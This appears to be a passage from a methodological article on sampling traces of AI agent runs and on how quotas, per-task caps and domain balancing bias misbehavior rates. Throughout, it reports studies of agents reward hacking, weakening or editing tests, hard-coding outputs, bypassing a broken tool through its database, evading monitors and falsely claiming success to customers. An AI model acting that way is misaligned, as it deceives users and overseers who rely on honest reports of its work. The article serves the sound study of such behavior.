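This also affects audits that follow one agent over time. The agent that games 10% of its passes and 1% of its failures might improve its success rate from 20% to 80% over a year of training. Its true rate of gaming would almost triple, from 2.8% to 8.2%, but audits with the same half-and-half quota would report 5.5% both times.

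The 6% figure is the rate that A and B would both show if each succeeded in half its runs. A researcher can learn from it that the difference between them comes entirely from how often they fail. But a company choosing between them will get a rate of 3.6% or 8.4%. Equalizing success rates is harder to justify when measuring gaming, because a successful cheat changes the run's outcome.

### Random and convenient ways to fill a quota

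So far, the auditor has filled each quota by drawing at random from all the failed runs or all the successful ones, so weights can correct the overall rate. An auditor can also fill a quota with convenient runs, such as the first 200 failures in a folder, the shortest ones, or the ones that colleagues have mentioned. A report may describe this sample in the same way ("200 successful and 200 failed runs"), but weights can't correct its overall rate.

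Suppose the example archive stores its traces in alphabetical order by domain. An auditor who takes the first 200 failures and the first 200 successes will read only coding runs, since "coding" comes before "customer service". Misbehavior occurs in 15% of those failures and 2% of those successes. Weighting these rates by the archive's true shares of failures and successes gives an overall misbehavior rate of 5.1% instead of 4.2%.

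Survey statisticians were slow to agree that this mattered. Ken Brewer recounts in a history of survey sampling that the International Statistical Institute accepted both random and purposive sampling at its 1925 meeting in Rome. In purposive sampling, researchers pick a set of units that they expect to resemble the population. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) challenged the idea that the two methods were equally good.

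One of Neyman's examples came from Italy, where the statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose which records of the 1921 census to keep before the authorities destroyed the rest. To represent the whole country, they purposively selected 29 of its 214 districts. They had calculated that 29 districts drawn at random would probably not match the national average income closely. Neyman pointed out that their choice of such large units had largely determined that result. Brewer describes how Neyman used the failure of a large purposive sample to argue for randomization. *Sample survey theory and methods*, another history of the field, credits Neyman's 1934 paper with laying the foundations of probability sampling, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

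Opinion pollsters in the United States kept using quotas. They told interviewers how many men, women, young people and old people to question, but CBS News notes that interviewers could choose the individuals more or less on their own. The method failed publicly in the 1948 presidential election. *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* lists the forecasts of Crossley, Gallup and Roper, which all used quota sampling. They predicted that Harry Truman would get 45%, 44% and 38% of the vote, respectively, and lose to Thomas Dewey, but Truman won by 50% to 45%.

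The Social Science Research Council set up a panel to investigate the failure and published its report as *The pre-election polls of 1948* (Mosteller, 1949). The panel recommended ending quotas and using probability sampling at every stage of selection. The pollsters' overconfidence also contributed to the failure, according to CBS News.

The pollsters set their quotas to match the population, so they had roughly the right number of people in each group, but they let interviewers choose which people. That mistake can't be fixed from the sample alone. An auditor who draws 200 successful and 200 failed runs at random chooses the runs properly but has the wrong number in each group, which one line of arithmetic can fix.

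### Case-control studies

Medical researchers have long used samples with fixed numbers of each outcome. In a case-control study, they recruit a set number of people with a disease (the cases) and a set number without it (the controls), then compare how many in each group had an earlier exposure, such as smoking. The study can't show how common the disease is, because the researchers chose how many people with the disease to include. The share of smokers among all participants also doesn't show how common smoking is in the general population.

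An audit with an outcome quota has the same structure, with failure in place of the disease and misbehavior in place of smoking. The misbehavior rates within each group are still valid, and so is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of misbehavior in the two groups. In the full example archive, 280 failed runs misbehave and 2,120 don't, while 140 successful runs misbehave and 7,460 don't. The odds ratio is (280/2,120) ÷ (140/7,460), or about 7.0. The half-and-half sample gives the same value on average, apart from a small-sample effect, because changing the number of failed runs scales the counts with and without misbehavior by the same factor.

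The quota does change other comparisons. In the archive, 67% of misbehaving runs fail, but in the half-and-half sample about 86% do. An auditor who uses the second figure to claim that "most agents that misbehave go on to fail" is partly describing the quota. Neither figure shows that misbehavior causes failure, since an agent may start cheating because it is already failing.

Auditors can usually look up the share of failed runs in the archive's index. This gives them an advantage over many medical researchers, who may not know how common a disease is in the population their hospital patients came from.

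### Harness-Bench

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used an outcome quota and documented it carefully. The study compared agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools, manages what the model sees and handles errors. It paired seven harnesses with ten models and ran each of the 70 configurations once on each of 274 general office and programming tasks. Seven of the models also attempted 26 tasks involving images or other non-text material, bringing the total to 20,454 runs.

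To study how agents go wrong, the researchers sampled 80 general runs from each configuration, 20 that had received full credit and 60 that had not. They initially divided the 60 equally among runs that scored zero, runs that scored above zero but below 0.8, and runs that scored at least 0.8 without full credit. When a configuration had too few runs in one of these bands, they took all of them and filled the remaining places from the other bands. Within each band, they spread the sample across task types and used a fixed random ordering to choose the runs. The full sample contained 5,600 general runs.

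Yao and colleagues kept the inclusion probability of every sampled run. They also added 676 runs to the analysis, mostly successful runs matched to particular failures, but left these out of the percentages. They used a language model to label six kinds of error, and they warn that the resulting counts are not weighted estimates of how common the errors are across the benchmark.

The most common kind was the verification error, in which an agent's check or claim of completion conflicts with the visible evidence or overlooks an explicit requirement. Some of these errors would count as misbehavior under an audit rubric for false claims, and others are honest oversights. Verification errors appeared in 948 runs, or 16.9% of the sample, and only 24 of those runs had received full credit.

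The published tables allow a rough correction. Across all 70 configurations, 26.22% of general runs received full credit. Applying that share to the two groups' error rates gives:

0.2622 × 24/1,400 + 0.7378 × 924/4,200 = 16.7%

The next table repeats this calculation for tool-calling errors, and for verification errors on the non-text tasks. On the non-text tasks, the individual configurations' success rates imply that 16.9% of all runs received full credit.

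| Error | Full-credit runs with the error | Other runs with the error | Raw rate | Reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, general tasks | 24 of 1,400 (1.7%) | 924 of 4,200 (22.0%) | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| Tool call, general tasks | 197 of 1,400 (14.1%) | 497 of 4,200 (11.8%) | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Verification, non-text tasks | 2 of 132 (1.5%) | 215 of 456 (47.1%) | 36.9% | 39.4% |

The first correction is small, even though the two groups' rates differ by 20.3 points, because the quota happened to be close to the true share for these models on these tasks. Runs without full credit made up 75% of the sample, and their true share was 73.78%, so the bias is 0.0122 × 20.3 points, or about a quarter of a point. With a half-and-half quota, the raw rate would have been 11.9%, almost five points too low. The 75% quota could also be badly off for models that succeed more often.

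Tool errors are slightly *more* common among full-credit runs. Agents usually notice these errors and recover, as they did in 90% of the cases labeled in the general sample. Because the two groups have such similar error rates, almost any quota would produce about the same overall rate.

On the non-text tasks, the correction adds 2.5 points. Full-credit runs were rarer there, and the sampling plan reserved a few places for each score band that had any runs. As a result, full-credit runs made up 22% of the sample but 17% of all runs.

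These reweighted figures are approximate because they use one weight for all full-credit runs and another for all other runs, although the actual weights differ between configurations. Full-credit rates on the general tasks ranged from about 17% to 36%. In the configuration with the lowest rate, 47 of the 274 runs received full credit and 20 of those entered the sample, so each sampled run represents 2.35 full-credit runs. In the configuration with the highest rate, each represents 4.9. The runs without full credit also came from three score bands with different selection probabilities, and the tables don't show how many errors of each kind fell in each band. An exact calculation needs the individual records and the selection probabilities that the researchers kept.

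The raw rates are also uncertain for a reason unrelated to the quota. About a fifth of all the annotated runs had too little evidence to decide whether there was an error, and these runs are counted as having none.

The fixed quota distorts comparisons between configurations more than it distorts the overall rate. Suppose every configuration had verification errors in 1.7% of its full-credit runs and 22% of the rest. Each would have the same 16.9% rate in the sample, but the true rates would range from 14.7% for the configuration that succeeds most often to 18.5% for the one that succeeds least often.

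### False success in customer service

Some behaviors can occur only in failed runs. One is false success, in which an agent tells a customer that it has done something, such as issue a refund, when the system's records show that it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success in 9,876 public runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so it identifies failures without relying on anything the agent wrote.

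Advani searched the agent's last message in each of the 1,730 failures for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", and phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". In 616 failures the message only claimed success, and these count as false successes. Another 753 were honest failures, and the remaining 361 were ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success among failed runs | False success among all runs |
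|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6.2% |

The study emphasizes the rates among failures, and its 36% figure measures how often a failure goes unannounced. A company that wants to know how many customers will leave with a false confirmation needs the 6.2% figure. A customer who has just received a confirmation needs to know what share of confirmations are false. That share would be about 7% if every successful run also ended with a claim of success.

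A half-and-half sample of these runs would give 17.8%, which is not the answer to any of these questions. Successful runs contain no false successes by definition, so the raw rate under any quota is 36% times the share of the sample that the auditor set aside for failed runs.

All of these figures are uncertain because some cases are ambiguous. If every ambiguous case were a false success, the rate would rise to 56% of failures and 9.9% of all runs.

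Advani also examined older models on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. The headline rate of false successes there is 75.8%, but its denominator is even narrower. It includes only failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its work, and only for two types of agent that sometimes report their own failure. Of all 3,510 runs by those two types, 1,425 were false successes, or 41%, which is still a very high rate.

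Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), whose work Advani describes, took the opposite approach on an earlier version of the customer service benchmark. They looked only at successful runs and found that between 27% and 78% of them broke procedural rules, for example by skipping a required policy check. That range and the 36% for false success cover different runs, so adding or comparing them would be a mistake. To get rates across all runs, readers have to multiply the range by the share of runs that succeeded and the 36% by the share that failed.

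### Faithful reasoning among correct answers

Studies of reasoning often include only runs with correct answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* measures how much this choice changes measured faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reaches its answer. Although faithfulness is desirable, the same arithmetic applies to rates of misbehavior.

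The researchers gave models arithmetic problems with linked steps, then posed each problem again with one intermediate value changed and checked whether the model's answer followed from the new value. A program calculated the right answer to both versions, so the researchers could score the second answer even when the model had got the original problem wrong. Most studies can't do that, because everyday reasoning tasks rarely have a single correct answer after such a change.

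The main experiment used the model GLM-5.3 and 1,000 problems:

| Answer to the original problem | Right answer after the change | Wrong or missing answer after the change | Share right after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 299 | 216 | 58.1% |
| Incorrect | 208 | 277 | 42.9% |
| All | 507 | 493 | 50.7% |

Looking only at correct answers raises the estimate from 50.7% to 58.1%, a difference of 7.4 points. Incorrect answers make up 48.5% of the population and none of the sample, so the bias formula gives (0 − 0.485) × (42.9 − 58.1), which is also 7.4 points.

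The researchers also write the gap as Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1). Here A is 1 if the model responds correctly to the change, C is 1 if it answers the original problem correctly, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much the two vary together. The covariance of two such yes-or-no variables equals P(C = 1) × P(C = 0) × (the rate of A among correct answers minus the rate among incorrect ones). Dividing by P(C = 1) leaves the share of incorrect answers times the difference in rates, which is the quota formula with q set to zero. The formula holds whatever the reason for the association between A and C.

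Part of the gap arises because selecting correct answers also selects easier problems. Problems with a single step that the researchers could change made up 11.5% of the full set but 16.7% of the correct answers, while the share with seven or more such steps fell from 32.6% to 22.7%. Differences in the number of these steps account for about 43% of the gap, and the researchers could not attribute the rest.

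Three other models that made mistakes also had positive gaps, of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, although the first two were small enough to be due to chance. Two models that answered everything correctly had no gap, as the formula requires. The researchers counted missing or unreadable answers as wrong. Leaving those answers out made all four gaps smaller but did not eliminate any of them.

The researchers checked which runs were analyzed in 18 earlier papers. Some analyses included only correct answers, some included all answers, and others selected runs by a different rule, such as whether the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Some papers even used different rules for different experiments, so the reported percentages are hard to compare even when they measure similar things.

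This kind of selection could also rank models in the wrong order. In a simulation with invented models, the researchers gave one model a true faithfulness of 45% and another 70%. When they counted only correct answers, the first scored 50.4% and the second 30.8%. This reversal requires models that often reach the right answer by a shortcut that bypasses their written reasoning. The researchers detected no such shortcuts in their main experiments with real models.

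## Limits on the number of traces per task

Archives of agent runs rarely hold the same number of runs for every task, because evaluators rerun tasks while debugging them, repeat cheap tasks more often than expensive ones, and merge logs from several experiments. Some auditors therefore take at most two or three traces from any one task. This per-task cap lets them read traces from more tasks, but it can change what the raw percentage measures, even if they pick the traces at random.

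### Reasons for a cap

Tasks start to repeat quickly. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a study of how to label what customer service agents do, divided 192 different traces into six batches of 32. The sixth batch covered 26 tasks, 16 of which had appeared in earlier batches through other runs. The first batch produced 973 records of agent actions, about 30 per trace, so near-duplicates take significant time to read.

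The coding part of the example archive has the same problem. Suppose its 8,000 runs divide like this:

| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | Share that misbehave | Runs that misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 8% | 320 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 1.2% | 48 |
| 440 | | 8,000 | 4.6% | 368 |

A plain random draw of 400 coding traces takes about 200 from the 40 busy tasks, or about five per task. The other 200 come from the 400 quiet tasks, and the draw misses about 240 of those tasks. Reading one trace per task covers all 440 tasks with 440 traces, which is useful when looking for new kinds of misbehavior. An agent also tends to behave similarly across runs of the same task, so the fifth trace from a task usually adds less information than the first.

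### The effect on the rate

Suppose a task has M runs and the auditor picks at most c of them at random. Each run of that task then has this inclusion probability:

π = min(1, c/M)

With a cap of 5 traces per task, a run of a busy task has a 1 in 20 chance of being read, and a run of a quiet task has a 1 in 2 chance. The next table shows the average result under several caps.

| Cap | Traces from busy tasks | Traces from quiet tasks | Misbehaving traces | Raw rate | Weighted rate |
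|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 40 | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 800 | 4,000 | 112 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 208 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| None | 4,000 | 4,000 | 368 | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The weights work the same way here as in a sample with an outcome quota. Under the cap of 5, the auditor finds 16 misbehaving traces from busy tasks, each representing 20 runs, and 24 from quiet tasks, each representing 2. Together they represent 320 + 48 = 368 misbehaving runs, or 4.6% of the 8,000 runs.

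The raw 1.8% is also a correct answer, but to a different question. If pᵢ is the misbehavior rate on task i, Mᵢ is its number of runs and T is the number of tasks, there are two natural averages:

run average = Σ Mᵢpᵢ / Σ Mᵢ

task average = (1/T) × Σ pᵢ

With a cap of 5, the sample contains exactly five traces from every task, so each task counts equally and the raw rate estimates the task average, which is (40 × 8% + 400 × 1.2%)/440, or 1.8%. Any cap up to 10 gives the same result in this archive, because every task has at least 10 runs.

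A cap of 50 traces per task is harder to defend without weights. It removes half the runs from tasks with many runs and none from tasks with few, so the unweighted 3.5% is neither the average over all runs nor the average over tasks. A cap of 40 or 60 would give a different rate.

The cap can also raise the rate. Suppose the 40 busy tasks misbehave in 1.2% of runs and the 400 quiet ones in 8%. This could happen if developers rerun well-tested tasks and leave the flawed ones alone. The run average is still 4.6%, but a cap of 5 gives 7.4%, and a cap of 50 gives 5.7%.

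The gap between the two averages has a simple form:

run average − task average = Cov(Mᵢ, pᵢ) / (average of Mᵢ)

The covariance across tasks is positive when frequently run tasks have higher misbehavior rates and negative when they have lower ones. The two averages are equal if every task has the same number of runs, or if the number of runs has no linear relation to the misbehavior rate.

### Choosing between the run average and the task average

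The run average suits questions about how much misbehavior occurs in a given workload. A company whose customers ask for the 40 busy tasks ten times as often as the others should expect misbehavior in 4.6% of its runs and plan its monitoring around that figure. The task average of 1.8% would understate the number of incidents by more than half.

The number of times each benchmark task is run often reflects only the evaluators' schedule. Suppose two agents have identical misbehavior rates on each of 440 tasks. One team ran every task 10 times. The other team did the same, except that it ran the 40 exploitable tasks 100 times each while investigating them. Averaged over runs, the agents' misbehavior rates are 1.8% and 4.6%. Averaged over tasks, both rates are 1.8%, so the task average is the better basis for comparing the agents.

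The task average depends on what counts as one task. If a developer generates 50 tasks from a single flawed template, the average counts the flaw 50 times, and a cap of two traces per task still admits 100 traces from that template. In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, a technical report on the office agent Occamy-1.0, the Accio Team (2026) warns that tasks built from the same structure can look diverse while posing essentially the same problem. An auditor with tasks like these should cap the number of traces per template, or at least check how many come from each one.

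The two averages can also disagree about the difference between two measurements. Each coding task studied by Xu and colleagues had one run but many questions about it, so they could either pool the questions or give every task equal weight. They measured the gap between the full record and the agent's reports a second time, with a pipeline built on another language model. On 37 tasks, the second pipeline's gap was smaller than the first's by 0.8 percentage points with pooled questions and 2.9 points with equal task weights. On a separate set of 12 tasks, it was smaller by 5.8 points with pooling and 2.9 points with equal weights. These differences are small relative to their uncertainty, but an author who chose the average after seeing the results could reach rather different conclusions. For a separate check of their scores against human graders, Xu and colleagues chose equal task weights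 in advance.

Auditors can calculate either average from the same sample, as long as every task had a chance of being included. The run average gives each trace its ordinary design weight, and the task average divides that weight by the task's number of runs. A plain random draw of 400 coding traces contains about 16 misbehaving traces from busy tasks and 2.4 from quiet ones. Dividing the weights by 100 for busy tasks and 10 for quiet ones gives a task average of about 1.8%, without any cap on traces per task.

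### Random, first and best runs

The formula min(1, c/M) holds only if the auditor picks randomly among a task's runs. "At most five traces per task" could also mean the first five in the folder or the five with the highest scores.

The first runs may differ from later ones because developers change the task or the agent between runs. Suppose each busy task had a loophole that its developers closed after the 20th run, so all 8 of its misbehaving runs are among the first 20. An auditor who reads the first five runs of each task finds two misbehaving runs per busy task, or 80 in all, plus about 24 from the quiet tasks. With the usual weights, the estimate is 20.6%, more than four times the true rate. If all the misbehavior on the busy tasks came after the 20th run, the same procedure would give 0.6%. Weighting makes the error worse in both cases because it scales up the first five runs as if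 they were typical of all hundred.

A limit that keeps the "first" traces for each task may keep the first to finish. If several runs start together, the short ones are saved earlier, and the limit excludes the long ones.

Keeping only the highest-scoring runs of each task selects on outcome, as an outcome quota within each task would. Suppose 20 of a task's 100 runs get full marks, including all 8 that cheated. If an auditor reads five of those 20, about 40% of the traces will show cheating, compared with 8% of all the task's runs. An audit of false success claims would underestimate their rate, because the failed runs have been dropped.

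The Accio Team found a related danger when selecting tasks and runs for training. One kind of synthetic task required a tool that didn't work, but an agent could still pass in some of 16 attempts by reading the tool's underlying database directly. A filter that keeps tasks with some passing attempts would keep that task, and training would then reward the exploit. The team now applies the same safeguards when it selects data as when it trains.

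### Capping without changing the rate

A cap of 5 on all 440 coding tasks still means reading 2,200 traces. An auditor who can read only 400 might draw 80 tasks at random and read five runs of each. The inclusion probability is then the chance of drawing the task multiplied by the chance of drawing the run:

busy task: (80/440) × (5/100) = 1/110

quiet task: (80/440) × (5/10) = 1/11

This sample contains about seven busy tasks, with about three misbehaving traces between them. Each of those traces represents 110 runs, so together they make up about 87% of the weighted total. The estimate is correct on average but varies a lot from sample to sample.

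A better design for the run average gives busy tasks a higher chance of entering the sample. With the same budget, the auditor can take all 40 busy tasks and a random 40 of the 400 quiet ones, then read five random runs of each. A run of a busy task has a 5/100 chance of being read, and a run of a quiet task has a (1/10) × (5/10) chance, so both have a 1 in 20 chance. Every trace therefore has the same weight, no task contributes more than five traces, and the raw rate averages 4.6%.

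Survey statisticians call this method "probability proportional to size" sampling. The sample covers only 80 tasks, so an auditor who mainly wants to find new kinds of misbehavior may still prefer one trace from each of the 440 tasks.

### When a few tasks produce most of the misbehavior

The choice of cap matters most when a few tasks account for most of the misbehavior. In an extreme example, the Accio Team's latest audit of Occamy-1.0 found four confirmed cases of reward hacking among 4,352 traces (0.09%), all from repeated runs of a single task.

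The audit first used software to screen the traces for signs of tampering, including unusually high rewards for little work. Reviewers then examined every trace in the context of its task, and anything suspicious got a second, independent review. Finally, the team compared the most serious cases with the raw tool calls and the grader's evidence. The count of four is cautious because the team confirmed a case only if it could connect a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and marked cases with missing evidence as unknown.

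The team concludes that the hacking it saw came mainly from defects in tasks and graders, not from strategic deception by the model. The concentration of four cases in one task does suggest that something about that task made hacking easy. But the model still had to take the opportunity, and four cases from one task are weak evidence of what it would do with a different flaw.

A cap could easily hide a pattern like this. Suppose the 4,352 traces came from 272 tasks with 16 runs each, and an auditor reads two random runs per task, or 544 traces. The sample has a 55% chance of containing none of the four hacks, a 40% chance of containing one (a reported rate of 0.18%), and a 5% chance of containing two (0.37%). The average over many audits is the correct 0.09%, since every task has the same number of runs, but most audits would report no hacking. An auditor who found one case could not tell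 from the sample that hacking recurs across runs of that task.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger example, with 173,561 traces of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, solving programming problems. The researchers told the model to make the visible tests pass "by any means necessary", so the rates don't describe ordinary use. In one setting the model could edit the tests, and in the other it could change only its own solution. The researchers counted attempted shortcuts, such as weakening a test or hard-coding an expected output. They classified a shortcut as a successful exploit if the work passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

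| Set of problems | Behavior | Share of runs | Problems with at least one case | Share of cases on the three worst problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests, training set | Attempt | 19.4% | 353 of 375 | 4% |
| Editable tests, training set | Successful exploit | 0.5% | 52 of 375 | 42% |
| Editable tests, test set | Attempt | 16.3% | 155 of 190 | 18% |
| Editable tests, test set | Successful exploit | 2.2% | 20 of 190 | 80% |
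| Read-only tests, test set | Attempt | 21.6% | 88 of 125 | 11% |
| Read-only tests, test set | Successful exploit | 17.0% | 73 of 125 | 14% |

When the model could edit the tests, it tried shortcuts on most problems, but they rarely worked. The rate of successful exploits was more than four times as high in the test set as in the training set, although the attempt rate was slightly lower. Three problems account for most of that difference. Without them, the test set's rate is about 0.45%, close to the training set's 0.5%.

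Those three problems must also have had more runs than usual, because they account for about 266 successful exploits, and three average problems in that set would have only 240 runs between them. The run average and the task average differ when tasks with high misbehavior rates also have more runs.

A cap limits how much one unusual task can change a raw rate. With two traces from each of the 190 tasks, a single task can move the rate by at most about half a percentage point. Without a cap, a task that makes up a tenth of the archive can move it by ten percentage points. The limit is useful if the unusual task is an artifact of the benchmark, but harmful if the task is something customers do every day.

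Misbehavior can also be concentrated in a few tasks without creating a gap between the averages. Jiang and colleagues reran the 125 read-only problems 32 times each, with instructions that no longer encouraged shortcuts. The model took 37 shortcuts in the 4,000 runs, all on 10 problems. Both averages are 0.9% because every problem had the same number of runs. But a cap of two traces per problem would leave 250 traces, with only about 2.3 shortcuts expected among them.

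### Caps in published studies

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, had a practical reason to limit repeated traces of the same task. They restarted a coding agent from many points in its failed runs to find where its chance of success had collapsed. This took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, so every near-duplicate required a lot of computation.

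The researchers had run 150 tasks eight times each, and sampled failures only from tasks with two to six successful runs. That left 84 failed runs from 21 tasks. Their original cap of two failed runs per task would have allowed at most 42, short of their target of 60, so they raised the cap to three before selecting any runs and ended up with 58. Changing the cap before selection is much safer than changing it after seeing the results, when a researcher could choose the cap that gives the answer they prefer.

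In this study, M in the formula is the number of a task's eight runs that failed. A task with two failures contributes both, while a task with six contributes three, so each of its failures has about a 1 in 2 chance of selection. The exact chances differ because the sample was also balanced by length. With weights ranging only from about 1 to 2, the cap probably had a modest effect on the results. The restriction to 21 tasks matters more, because it left about 300 of the agent's roughly 384 failures, out of 1,200 runs, with no chance of selection.

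The same cap can limit some agents' samples more than others'. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a weaker agent, which had 44 tasks in the eligible range, and collected the full 60 failures from 33 of them. That is an average of 1.8 failures per task, compared with 2.8 for the first agent. Any difference between the two samples therefore partly reflects how many failures each task contributed.

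A cap can also apply within strata. To check the labels in HACKTRACE, a human annotator read 305 traces, grouped by label and by whether the model could edit the tests. Jiang and colleagues allowed at most two traces per problem in each group, so a few heavily exploited problems could not supply most of the examples. A problem that appeared in several groups could still contribute more than two traces. The annotator agreed with the labels on 97.0% of the traces, and the researchers note that such rates describe the groups and not the whole collection. Correcting these rates with min(1, 2/M) alone would not be enough, because each group also had a fixed size, such as 60 traces labeled as test tampering.

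Harness-Bench set a minimum number of runs per task type instead of a maximum. Within each score band, it sampled at least two runs of every type that had enough, then filled the remaining places from the types in proportion to the runs they had left. This makes runs of rare types more likely to be selected, much as a cap does for runs of rarely attempted tasks.

The effect of such limits can be small. Xu and colleagues capped the number of questions about each run, and their sampling somewhat favored the most important facts, which were 57% of those eligible but 63% of those sampled. Adding importance to the original category weights moved the main result from 40.7 to 41.5 percentage points. In a smaller comparison of three agent harnesses on 12 tasks, the same correction moved the results by 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5 points.

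## Balancing the sample across domains

A random sample of 400 traces from the example archive contains about 320 coding traces and 80 customer service traces. An auditor who wants to examine both domains closely may instead read 200 from each. This is called domain balancing, and it works well for comparing the two domains, but the raw percentage of misbehavior in a balanced sample is not the archive's overall rate.

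### Comparing domains

Agents in the archive misbehave in 4.6% of coding runs (368 of 8,000) and 2.6% of customer service runs (52 of 2,000). If the auditor draws traces at random within each domain, the estimates of both rates are unbiased, however many traces come from each. Balancing mostly improves the estimate for the smaller domain. In a sample of 400 traces, taking 200 from customer service instead of the proportional 80 reduces the standard deviation of that domain's estimate from 1.8 percentage points to 1.1. The standard deviation of the estimated difference between the domains falls only from 2.1 points to 1.9. The true difference is 2 points, so 400 traces are too few to establish it with either split.

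The raw percentage of misbehaving traces in the balanced sample averages 3.6%, as found earlier. An average sample contains 9.2 misbehaving coding traces and 5.2 misbehaving customer service traces. With design weights of 40 for coding and 10 for customer service, these represent 368 + 52 = 420 runs, or 4.2% of all runs.

This weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for a sample of 320 coding and 80 customer service traces, so an auditor who needs only the archive's overall rate loses precision by balancing the sample.

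### Choosing the population shares

The weights of 40 and 10 restore the archive's own mix of 80% coding and 20% customer service. That mix is one choice among several. For any mix of domains:

overall rate = Σ (share of the domain × misbehavior rate in the domain)

| Population | Coding | Customer service | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the archive | 80% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Equal weight by choice | 50% | 50% | 3.6% |
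| A company that mostly serves customers | 30% | 70% | 3.2% |

The two domain rates don't determine an overall rate. Until someone chooses the shares, it could be anything from 2.6% to 4.6%.

Weighting domains by their shares of the archive requires no outside data, and it is the right choice when the archive is the subject, such as when a benchmark's maintainers want to know how many of their published results are tainted. But these shares, like the run average, depend on how often the evaluators ran each task. Four times as many customer service runs would lower the overall rate to 3.6%, even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

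Equal weights avoid this dependence on run counts. They suit a comparison of several models when nobody knows how customers will use the models, and they keep a large domain from outweighing a small one. As with the task average, though, the result depends on where the evaluators draw the boundaries. Splitting coding into web programming and data analysis, each with a 4.6% rate, raises the equal-weight average from 3.6% to 3.9%.

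Weighting domains by their share of deployment shows how often misbehavior will happen in real use, which is usually what customers and regulators want to know. Few benchmarks do this. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reviews several well-known language model benchmarks and finds that they mostly give every task or scenario equal weight. BIG-bench, for example, averages over 204 tasks, many of them deliberately unusual, so its average does not describe typical use. The paper recommends publishing a second score, weighted by actual usage, for a small number of common settings. It also suggests weighting by each scenario's stakes. A misbehavior figure weighted that way would be an index of harm, not a share of runs.

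### Shares from real traffic

Benchmarks can differ a lot from real use, even within coding. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from real requests to coding agents. It collected about 20,000 traces from June and July 2026, identified 14,603 as coding work, and compared those with 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark family based on real software issues. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 13.8% of the coding traces that had a task label.

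Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of bug fixes and 2% of other tasks. Its overall rate would be 7.4% if bug fixes were as common as in SWE-bench, and 3.1% if they were as common as in the traffic. The share of bug fixes in the traffic is uncertain, because nearly half of the coding traces had no task label. If none of those were bug fixes, the share would be about 7%.

Shi and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of traces per day, which is domain balancing with days in place of domains. A trace from a busy day was therefore less likely to be selected than one from a quiet day. Suppose an agent service handles 10,000 traces on each weekday and 4,000 on each weekend day. If its agents misbehave in 4% of weekday traces and 8% of weekend traces, the true rate for the week is 4.6%, but a sample with equal numbers per day gives 5.1%. An auditor can correct this by weighting each trace by its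 day's traffic divided by the number of traces drawn that day. This weighting probably wouldn't change the comparison with SWE-bench much, because the gap in bug fixing is so wide.

OpenAI has tested whether real traffic gives better forecasts than tests that researchers design to be difficult. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Every eligible message had the same chance of selection. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the model's rate after release.

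The main alternative to the simulation was a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among types of disallowed content whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for those prompts. It was worse at forecasting the rates themselves. Only 11 of its 20 category forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than assuming the rate would not change.

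Even a uniform sample of real traffic represents only the traffic it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, employee traffic, conversations with file attachments, API traffic, and all traffic from the coding agent Codex. They say that their rates best represent the traffic that remained. Reweighting ordinary chats can't produce a rate for coding agents.

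Deployment shares also go out of date. The researchers found that even with a perfect simulation, using conversations from the previous model's deployment would have put the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 off by a factor of about 2.5. Misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions during those weeks complicate the comparison. An audit that uses deployment shares should therefore give the dates they come from.

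### Transluce's public and internal sessions

The figure of nearly 2% for severe cheating in real coding sessions, cited earlier, comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026). The study examined about 8,600 sessions from two very different sources, the public dataset SWE-chat and coding work inside the research group Transluce. A model judge looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, and overselling, in which it makes misleading claims of success. It also marked which cases were severe. The last column below pools the two sources.

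| Severe behavior | Public sessions | Internal sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 | about 1.1% |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 | about 1.1% |

The article's opening summary gives a rate of around 2% for each behavior in 8,600 sessions, but that is the rate in the public sessions alone. The rate across all the sessions is a little over half as high. Further down, the article reports the two sources separately, with the number of sessions in each.

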